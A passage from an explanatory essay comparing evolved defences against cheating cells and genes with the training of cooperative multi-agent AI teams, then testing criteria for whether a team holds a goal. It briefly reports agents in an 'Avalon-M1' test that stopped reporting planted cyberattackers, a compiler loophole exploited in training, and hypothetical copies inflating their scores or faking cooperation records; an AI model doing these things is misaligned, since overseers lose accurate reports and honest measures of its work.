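In the Price equation example, the selfish member of a group with three altruists leaves 3.5 of the group's 11 offspring, so selfishness rises from 25 to 32 per cent. If each offspring then founds its own group by dividing into four, members of selfish groups have 2 offspring each and members of altruistic groups have 3. The selfish share therefore falls to 24 per cent in the next generation and 17 per cent in the one after.

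The other device is to separate the germ line early. After only four rounds of cell division, the nematode *C. elegans* sets aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm. If researchers remove those cells, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm. A mutation that arises later in any other cell dies with the worm. In some colonial sea squirts, which don't separate the germ line early, two colonies can fuse, and certain cell lineages then produce only germ cells and contribute nothing to the shared body.

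Many organisms lack one or both devices. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, often reproduces by budding, so a bud can inherit a mixture of cell variants. According to *Multicellularity in animals*, selection among an animal's own cells is usually possible, although the cells typically cooperate.

Howe and colleagues compared 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae to find out whether separating the germ line early and passing through a single-cell bottleneck allowed more complex bodies to evolve. Lineages that separate the germ line early had more cell types for their size, mainly because of a strong correlation among animals. A strict single-cell bottleneck was not related to the number of cells or cell types. The researchers couldn't tell whether an early germ line helps by reducing conflict or in some other way, such as making development more flexible.

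Insect colonies rely more on policing than teams aligned by a designer do. *Key Invariants in the Evolution of Sociality Across Taxa* describes workers attacking other workers that try to reproduce, destroying their eggs or inhibiting their behaviour. Close relatives have less conflict to police, and *The evolution of competition and policing* cites data on wasps in which policing was most intense in the groups with the lowest relatedness.

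Fair meiosis limits competition between genes. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each of a gene's two copies an equal chance of reaching the next generation, so a gene can do better only by helping its carrier reproduce. Meiotic drivers, such as the *t* haplotype in mice, break this rule. Some kill the eggs or sperm that lack them, so a parent with one copy can pass the driver to up to 100 per cent of its offspring, according to *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers*.

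Drivers often harm their carriers, so selection favours genes that suppress drive. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* describes the arms races that result. In *Mendel's First Law*, Veller (2022) modelled the process and found that suppressors spread faster the more closely they are linked to the driver, so the genes that restore fair inheritance can be ones whose own transmission the driver affects. Biologists often credit suppression instead to genes inherited independently of the driver, since these bear the cost of drive and can't share its gains.

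Bourke notes that the first clonal bodies could be free of conflict because their single-celled ancestors had already brought drivers and other selfish elements under control.

### What is left for these devices to do in a trained team

| Evolved device | Nearest counterpart in training | Work left under shared weights and a common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single-cell bottleneck | Copying one network to every member after each update | None, because no variants arise inside the team |
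| Early germ line | None; every member's experience changes the network they all run | None, for the same reason |
| Policing | A common reward, which leaves no private gain from cheating | None, unless members bear private costs |
| Fair meiosis | Counting members' experience equally in each update | None, because no member has descendants |

Copying one network to every member is the training method that looks most like its evolved counterpart, the single-cell bottleneck. But a bottleneck works because a selfish mutant that passes through it produces a whole body of selfish cells, which then has to compete with other bodies. Training usually involves only one team, so if every member runs a selfish policy, there is no better team to replace them. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, both players learned to defect when each was trained on its own reward, even though they ran the same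 network throughout. Removing variation inside a team helps only if something favours good teams, and in gradient training that is the common reward.

In shared-weight training, what one member learns changes the weights that all members use, so a selfish habit can reach every member as easily as a useful one. By contrast, when an animal sets aside a germ line, changes in its body cells are not passed to offspring. A deployed language-model agent is more like a body cell, because the notes it takes during a task do not reach other copies unless it passes them on or engineers train on them.

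Fairness between members would start to matter if engineers trained several copies separately and then averaged their weights. If higher-scoring copies counted for more in the average, a copy that had learned to inflate its score would contribute more to the result, much as a meiotic driver gets into more than half of a carrier's sperm.

### When the outside pressure stops

Evolved cooperation can decay when the conditions that produced it change, because mutation and selection continue. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* reports that when relatedness was low in *Neurospora*, a fungus whose individuals can fuse with one another, selection favoured cheaters and cooperation broke down. In nature, the fungus has diverse recognition genes that allow fusion only between close relatives.

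Cooperation in a trained team with frozen weights does not decay in this way, because nothing in the team mutates or competes. It could break down if training resumes under a different reward.

In the evolved groups, the members themselves carry the protection against cheats. Honeybee workers tend to destroy other workers' eggs, and the fungus has recognition genes. In a trained team, the protection comes from the training program, which gives every member the same reward and a copy of the same weights. Members that never met a defector in training had no reason to learn to restrain one. Avalon-M1's agents would not join the planted attackers in the cyberattack test, but by the end of training they had stopped reporting them.

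### A shared motive, selected by group score

Several experiments fall between full design and full evolution. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, the researchers chose the levels at which selection acted and let evolution shape what the agents valued.

The experiments used two five-player games. In Cleanup, players collect apples worth 1 point each, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water source, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples regrow only where other apples remain nearby, so players who quickly pick every apple destroy the supply.

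Each agent had its own policy network. Some also had a reward network with two hidden units, which turned all five players' recent scores into an additional reward. The program kept a population of 50 policies and drew five for each of 500 parallel games. Agents learned by policy gradient during play. Over longer periods, the program copied the policies that earned the most points for themselves.

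| Reward networks | Partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | Total score near 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest |
| None | Grouped by how cooperative they had recently been | No better |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's score | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent, selected on that agent's score | Grouped by how cooperative they had recently been | Very high |
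| One shared by all five players, selected on the group's total score | Random | Very high |

All five players in a game shared one reward network, so none could have a more selfish one than its partners. In Price equation terms, this design set within-group selection on reward networks to zero. Selection on the policies still favoured agents that earned more for themselves, yet the groups cooperated. Learning may have outweighed this selection because it adjusted the policies continually, whereas the program could replace a policy only after it had played for four million steps.

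No one specified what the reward networks should reward. In the game Cleanup, they evolved to reward agents when other players received rewards, which is close to a common team reward. The game Harvest seemed to need a more complicated rule.

Players could also fine one another, which took 1 point from the player imposing the fine and 50 from the player fined. In Harvest, players fined one another more when each had its own reward network than when they shared a network based on recent scores. That resembles the wasps, which police more when they are less related, although a fine can also be an attack on a rival.

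The method has a practical limit because every agent could see exactly what every other agent had earned, which the researchers acknowledge is not typical of the real world.

### Digital cells that could form bodies

Moreno and Ofria left more to evolution. Their cells were computer programs on a grid. A cell with enough resource could place a daughter on a neighbouring square, destroying whatever was there. The daughter could stay in its parent's group or start a new one.

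In earlier experiments of this kind, by Heather Goldsby and colleagues, each multicellular organism had its own plot. When an organism reproduced, the system cleared a plot and seeded it with one cell. Moreno and Ofria removed the plots and let cells recognise members of their own group. In two of their four conditions, the resource supply favoured compact, medium-sized groups, while in the other two every cell received resource at the same rate. They also varied whether groups could contain smaller groups.

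Cells inside a group reproduced less than cells at the edge, where a daughter was more likely to replace an outsider than a relative. Cells also gave more resource to members of their group than to unrelated neighbours. Both patterns appeared in all four conditions, including those in which groups brought no advantage in collecting resource. Moreno and Ofria suggest that reliable kin recognition might be enough for some of this cooperation when cells compete for space and don't mix much.

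In two of the evolved strains, cell suicide accounted for 2 per cent and 15 per cent of deaths. The researchers replaced the suicide instructions with blanks and let the altered strains compete with the originals. The originals won 18 of 20 contests in one strain and all 20 in the other. The originals also won at least 18 of 20 contests against versions whose cells died at random at a similar rate, so the place or time of the deaths mattered.

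The designers still did much of the aligning. They built in a single-cell bottleneck by starting every new group from one cell. Groups also aged on a fixed schedule, losing first the ability to grow and then the ability to collect extra resource. Moreno and Ofria describe this rule as heavy-handed because it imposes a cycle of birth and death that organisms might otherwise have evolved. The experiment shows that cooperation can evolve when designers make kin groups easy to form, but it provides less evidence about how such groups would arise without that help.

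### Kinship as a setting

Rosseau and colleagues, whose kinship-weighted rewards reproduced Hamilton's rule, also tested agents that couldn't recognise one another and so had to treat all their neighbours alike. There were eight communities of eight agents, and each community had its own label of three genes with two variants each.

Whether Hamilton's rule favours cooperation depends on the average similarity between neighbours. If links between communities were as likely as links within them, neighbours would share 49 per cent of their genes on average, and cooperation would be favoured only if the benefit were more than about 2.03 times the cost. If links between communities were a tenth as likely, neighbours would share 75 per cent, and the benefit would have to be more than about 1.34 times the cost.

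The agents cooperated more as the benefit rose and as links between communities became rarer. Some cooperation also appeared without the kinship weighting. Hamilton's rule doesn't account for that, because these agents considered only their immediate payoff, which is always higher for defecting.

Agents in these experiments did not reproduce and could not change their labels, so selection could not act on kinship. Rosseau and colleagues plan a richer world in which agents reproduce and their labels mutate. A mutation would change whose payoffs an agent values. Some labels could then spread while others became rarer, and the designer would no longer fully control who cooperates with whom.

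### Transitions as a model for building AI

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that AI developers should imitate transitions in individuality, among other social processes. They reason that AI systems learn mainly from human-produced data, which may become a bottleneck. A system can also learn from data generated by its own behaviour, but that data stops being new once the behaviour settles. Evolution has kept producing novelty because organisms keep changing the problems that other organisms face, through competition, social relationships and transitions.

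In this account, a transition adds a larger unit that controls what its parts experience. For example, a developing mammal produces too many cells and keeps those that have formed the right connections. A larger unit could also free its parts from a bad equilibrium that none of them can escape on its own. If it changed what they all experienced so that each did better by cooperating, they would all switch together.

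Some evidence supports this last step. Shi and Liu got agents past traps like the one in the climbing game by first training them on altered rewards. The shared reward network in Cleanup was also a larger unit in this sense, since it changed the rewards of five players at once and they began to cooperate. Three of the researchers who ran that experiment later co-wrote the argument about transitions.

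In neither case did the agents keep innovating after they had solved the problem. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues say that current multi-agent algorithms still fail to do this, and that teams with aligned incentives tend to be brittle and to generalise poorly. One example is the Hanabi agents that could play only with partners who knew their private codes.

A deeper difficulty is that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues rely on competition as a source of novelty, but a transition suppresses competition among the parts, as they recognise. Cells in tissues can no longer survive alone, and the specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains. Clever parts may be more useful, but they are harder to control, and policing them takes resources. Transitions may therefore limit how much new data they can generate. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues see human culture as the main exception, because language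 lets people coordinate while still moving freely between groups.

Teams with shared weights need not follow the evolutionary path toward simpler members. Under a common reward, a skilled member has no private gain to pursue, so there is less reason to keep members simple, and one network has to contain the skills for every role. The weakness of these teams is that their members tend to act alike, which produces little new data. In the maze, the four copies of the language model tended to try the same door first unless they could send messages.

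### When competition inside the team returns

A shared reward doesn't protect a team if the engineers also select among its members by individual score. Suppose the ten robots have separate weights and the arena holds six small and four large tokens. Four pairs of robots each work on one large token, and the other two robots share the small ones. After each round, the engineers copy the highest-scoring robots over the lowest-scoring ones.

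| Round | Robots on small tokens | Points for each | Robots on large tokens | Points for each | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 46 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.75 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 | – | 6 |

In every round that includes both kinds of robot, the ones on small tokens score higher, because they also get a point for each large token that others deliver. Training on the common reward between rounds would favor large tokens instead, so the outcome would depend on whether training or copying was faster. If all ten robots ran the same weights, the copying would change nothing.

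Selection can also return without any copying, when engineers retrain the members separately. For example, two players that have learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma get 3 points each. If one trains further on its own reward while the other is frozen, the gradient with respect to its probability of cooperating is −2, so it learns to defect. It then gets 5 points and its partner gets 0. Because the two no longer share weights, this advantage lasts until someone retrains the partner. If the first player trains on the pair's total reward instead, the gradient is +1 and it continues to cooperate.

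When a team's members come from different owners, nobody may be able to set a common reward. Each owner is likely to keep the agents that do well for it, so agents that exploit their team-mates could spread, as the selfish robots did in mixed teams evolved on individual success. Bourke describes Jacobus Boomsma's distinction between closed groups, which take in no new genes after they form, and open societies, whose members can mate with outsiders. Boomsma thinks that only closed groups have ever become new organisms, although Bourke doubts that they had to be closed from the start. In this sense, a team assembled from several companies' agents is open, unlike a team of one developer's copies.

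The fungus deals with outsiders by refusing to fuse with them. A team could likewise admit only verified copies, but it would then lose the abilities of other companies' agents. Wasps with low relatedness rely on policing, and the equivalent for agents would be rules with penalties that the owners enforce. A third possibility is to group agents by past cooperation. This worked very well in Cleanup and Harvest for agents with separate policies and separate reward networks, but the program measured cooperation itself, and the agents had no way to fake it. Agents from competing owners would have a reason to fake a good record and perhaps the means.

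## Is the team, rather than its members, the bearer of the goal?

Training a team on one reward teaches every member to serve the same end. The result could be one agent with a goal, several agents that each have that goal, or something with no goal. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed criteria for telling these apart, and an imaginary team of two robots shows how the criteria differ.

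A heavy block stands midway between two walls, one of which is lit by a lamp. Two robots each grip the block either high or low and drive left or right. The block moves only if both grip at the same height and drive the same way. When it reaches the lit wall, both robots earn 2 points if they gripped high, which is faster, and 1 point if they gripped low. Each round starts with the block back in the middle and the lamp lighting the other wall. The robots run the same weights, and training has taught both to grip high and drive towards the lamp. The engineers have now frozen the weights.

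### Conditions from biology and philosophy

Biologists often explain behaviour by what an animal wants, as when they say that honeybee workers eat one another's eggs because they want the queen's young reared instead. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that such explanations require unity of purpose, meaning that an agent's goals are consistent with one another and its actions tend to further them. An ant infected with a liver fluke partly lacks this unity. It forages for its own benefit, but every evening climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, which helps the fluke get into a sheep.

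Okasha also distinguishes functions, which belong to traits, from goals, which belong to the whole organism. Each robot's driving has a function, and both functions serve the goal of delivering the block, so the pair has unity of purpose. The robots that left large tokens to their team-mates would lack this unity.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that companies, governments and universities can be agents. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit require an agent to have beliefs or other states that represent the world, desires or other states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them.

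A group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors agree to build a factory only if it is both needed and affordable. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is only needed, and one thinks it is only affordable. A majority accepts that it is needed and a majority accepts that it is affordable, but a majority votes against building it. To be consistent, the board has to overrule the majority on at least one question. The two robots never form a joint judgement, because nothing combines what one detects with what the other detects. The pair therefore fails List and Pettit's conditions, even if each robot's response to the lamp counts as a simple belief.

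Team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold developed, concerns how members decide. In standard game theory, each player asks "What should I do?", whereas Gold and Sugden's *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* (2007) considers players who ask "What should we do?" When the robots choose a grip, one that reasons individually can conclude only that it should match its partner's grip. A team reasoner compares the combinations, sees that two high grips earn the most, and grips high. *Theories of Team Agency* (2007) sets out this reasoning as explicit rules for getting from premises about the situation and the team's aims to an action.

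Gold and Sugden developed this approach because earlier definitions of a shared intention were too broad. One required each person to intend their own part and to believe that the other would do theirs, with further beliefs about each other's beliefs. Suppose two people can share a resource for 2 points each. If one demands it all and the other backs down, they get 3 and 0, and if both demand it, they fight and get −5 each. Where custom settles who makes the demand, each intends their part and expects the other to do theirs. They would meet the definition, although nobody would say they were cooperating. Gold and Sugden conclude that an intention is collective because of the reasoning that led to it.

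The robots' behaviour cannot show that they are team reasoners, because two individual reasoners who expected each other to choose the high grip would act the same way. A small frozen network may not reason at all. Training is a little closer to team reasoning, since each update changes the shared weights in a way that should raise the team's reward. But training moves in small steps and can get stuck on the low grip, whereas team reasoners would choose the high one at once.

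Gold and Sugden also discuss the philosopher Michael Bratman, who calls cooperation "pre-packaged" if the partners settle their roles in advance and then carry them out without further interaction. Singing a duet is different because the singers adjust to each other as they go. The robots' cooperation is pre-packaged, with their roles set during training.

### Tests of adaptation and prediction

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper introduces this definition with the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops water well, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

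To apply the definition, experimenters change how one variable affects another, let the system learn about the change, and see whether its behaviour changes. A variable counts as a decision if the rule behind it responds to such changes but stops responding once the variable has no further effects. A variable counts as a goal if the decision rule still responds to changes in it after the experimenters remove that variable's effects on everything else. For example, a mouse on an icy floor adjusts to how slippery the ice is only if its position affects whether it gets cheese. The cheese is therefore the goal, and the mouse's position is a means of getting it.

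By this definition, a frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt. The training process and the policy together are an agent, since training in a changed environment would produce a different policy. A thermostat is likewise an agent only together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater.

The procedure assigns decisions that serve one shared goal to a single agent, so it treats a team with a common reward as one agent. This result is not evidence about whether the team bears the goal, because Kenton and colleagues' proof that the procedure works assumes that different agents do not share a goal. They found that the procedure also merges a human and a robot assistant who want the same thing but know different things, and they regard that result as a mistake.

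MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. For every level of success that a system could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. They then choose the one that best predicts what the system does and compare it with a uniformly random guess:

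$$\mathrm{MEG}(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D} \Big(\log \hat\pi(D \mid o_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|D|}\Big)\Big].$$

Here π is the system's actual policy, π̂ is one of the predicting policies, *D* is a decision with |*D*| options, and *o* is what the system observes before deciding. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log probability of −0.50. A random guess has −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

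Each robot likewise scores 0.69 for its choice of direction if the goal is for the block to reach the lit wall and the robot's partner behaves as trained. The pair scores 1.39, and ten such robots together would score 6.93. The score rises with team size because there are more decisions to predict, so a higher score is not evidence that a team is more unified.

The score also depends on the target. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any policy without randomness gets the highest possible score if the target is its own actions. A robot would score 0.69 with its own drive commands as the target, even if the block were nailed to the floor.

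### Information that no member has alone

Synergy is information that several parts provide jointly but not individually. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for it in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all respond in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better if they respond differently from one another.

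Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a fictional personality, and 200 in which the agents also had an instruction to think about what the others might do. One of his measures is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}),$$

where *V* is the group's error, *X*ₖ is agent *k*'s guess, and *I* is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. A positive *S* means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when added together.

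The evidence for synergy came from the groups taken together. Only about 3.5 per cent of groups had a significant result on their own, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. The pooled test and the corrected averages were highly significant in every condition, but the evidence was strongest with plain instructions and weakest in the groups told to think about others (p = 0.02).

Still, only those last groups coordinated stably. In them, the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error, which they did not do in the other conditions. The third agent added no information beyond the best pair, so the stability came from agents moving together, not from synergy among three.

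Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy alone nor redundancy alone (information that agents duplicate) predicted success, but the combination did (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the study as a way to check whether a team is more than the sum of its parts. Riedl cautions that the study covers only one task, that synergy is hard to estimate from small samples, and that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition.

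A measure of synergy is a poor test for a shared goal, as the robot example shows. If *V* is the block's direction, which alternates each round, its current value gives one bit of information about the next round. Each robot's direction also gives one bit, so *S* is 1 − 2 = −1. Riedl notes that redundancy can make the measure negative.

A pair could score +1 by alternating each round between driving in the same direction and in opposite directions, with each robot's direction random when taken alone. Neither robot's direction would predict anything, but whether the two directions matched in one round would predict whether they match in the next. This pair would move the block in only half of the rounds, and often the wrong way.

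### Four changes to the pair

If the engineers change the reward so that the robots earn points for taking the block to the dark wall, and repeat the training, the robots learn to drive away from the lamp. The pair again has unity of purpose, now for a different goal, and scores 1.39 for reaching the dark wall. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, this is the only one of the four changes that reveals an agent, and that agent includes the training process.

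Next, the engineers rewire the original robots, without retraining them, so that a command to drive left moves them right. The robots give the same commands as before and now take the block to the dark wall every time. The pair scores 1.39 for reaching the dark wall, though nobody trained it to do that. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their measure covers behaviour in one set of conditions, and that a goal that fits there may not be the real one. They suggest checking whether the goal still fits after an intervention, as Kenton and colleagues do.

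A frozen network could adapt by watching which way the block moved and changing its commands, if it had memory and had been trained partly with reversed wheels. Adapting is harder when only one robot's wheels are reversed and neither robot can tell whose. The robots then pull against each other. If both react to the stuck block by reversing their commands, they still pull against each other, so the pair can correct the fault only if one robot reacts differently from the other.

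Replacing one robot with another copy changes nothing, but a robot from a separate training run may have learned the low grip, in which case the block never moves. Two team reasoners could move the block without practice, because each would work out that the high grip is best and expect the other to do the same. If both grips earned the same reward, they could not use this reasoning to choose one.

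Finally, if one robot is disabled, the other keeps gripping high and driving towards the lamp, round after round, without looking for help or trying something else. It therefore doesn't meet the requirements of an older account of goal-directedness that Okasha describes, by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. On that account, a system must reach its goal by various routes and compensate for disturbances, as the human body does when it keeps the water content of the blood near 90 per cent.

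| Criterion | As trained | New reward, retrained | Both robots' wheels reversed, not retrained | Partner from another run | Partner disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity of purpose | Yes | Yes, new purpose | Purposes agree, actions fail | Purposes agree, actions clash | No pair left |
| List and Pettit's conditions | No joint states | No joint states | No joint states | No joint states | No joint states |
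| Team reasoning | No | No | No | No | No |
| Adapts when its actions have new effects | No | Yes, with the training process | No | No | No |
| Goal-directedness of the pair towards the block's position | 1.39 | 1.39, for the dark wall | 1.39, for the dark wall | 0 | 0 |
| Synergy in the block's direction | −1 bit | −1 bit | −1 bit | 0 | 0 |

The criteria give the most similar results when one robot is disabled or comes from another run, since the pair does not count as successfully pursuing a goal under any of them. The results differ most for the pair working as trained, which has unity of purpose and the highest possible goal-directedness but fails the other tests. Its synergy is lower than when the block cannot move.

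### Four answers

One answer is that the team has the goal. Only the pair can bring the block to the wall, the reward measured nothing else, and one statement about what the pair is doing predicts what both robots do. List says in *Group agency and social ontology* that good social science often has to ascribe beliefs and aims to groups, although he thinks group agency is still founded in individuals. Gardner and Grafen's theory also gives some support, because the common reward leaves no competition within the pair.

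But each robot's behaviour is just as easy to explain separately. Each drives towards the lamp, which works as long as the other does the same. The pair does nothing to recover when one robot breaks down.

A team with more organisation might be a better candidate for having a goal of its own. Avalon-M1's chief executive could fire a specialist and hire another, so such a team could replace a failed member. But the chief executive alone would make that decision, which suggests that the goal belongs to it. The case for a team goal would be stronger if the remaining agents reorganised after losing the chief executive.

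Perhaps, then, each member has the goal. Everything that training changed is in the weights, and each robot has a complete set. An engineer could copy either robot to make a new pair, whereas a liver cell cannot normally grow into a new body.

However, a robot's behaviour fits the goal only when its partner has the right habits. The robot's goal-directedness towards the block falls from 0.69 to 0 when the partner is disabled, although its weights and commands stay the same. The robot's own disposition looks more like a habit of driving towards the lamp than the goal of moving a block. Training with many different partners could change that. If a robot tried the low grip after the high one failed, and called for help when neither worked, there would be much better reason to attribute the goal to it.

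Kenton and colleagues' definition favours a third answer, that the goal belongs to the training process and its designer. The frozen robots still fetch the block although the reward no longer exists, and only the training process would respond correctly if the reward changed. Kenton and colleagues emphasise that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

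This answer has an awkward consequence in biology. If the bearer of a goal has to include the process that created the organism, natural selection would share the goals of every animal it has produced. Okasha writes that Darwinism denies that evolution itself has a goal but allows that its products behave in goal-directed ways. A defender could reply that training, unlike evolution, has a designer who chose the reward.

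However, the training process can favor outcomes the designer doesn't want, as with the compiler loophole in Avalon-M1's training. Even the number of agents in the training process depends on how we describe it. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents in a learner with a separate actor and critic, but only one if the model of the learner leaves out some of the variables.

The remaining answer is that describing a team as having a goal is useful but not literally true. Okasha says that a honeybee does not really want anything when it eats an egg, but that describing it as if it did captures a real pattern, because its traits mostly serve one end. Gardner (2019) points out that people find some logical problems much easier when the problems involve agents with goals, so biologists who think this way are more likely to notice interesting patterns. An engineer could also benefit from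 asking what the pair of robots is trying to do, without assuming that anything in them is really trying to do it.

Useful descriptions can still mislead, and *Agential thinking* argues that biologists have rarely discussed the dangers of treating evolved things as agents. The rewired robots illustrate one of these dangers. The claim that they want the block at the dark wall predicts every move they make, but only until an engineer restores their wheels, whereas the claim that they drive towards the lamp predicts their commands both before and after the repair. Whether a description still predicts correctly after the repair depends on the robots, so their goals cannot be entirely a matter of how an observer chooses to talk.
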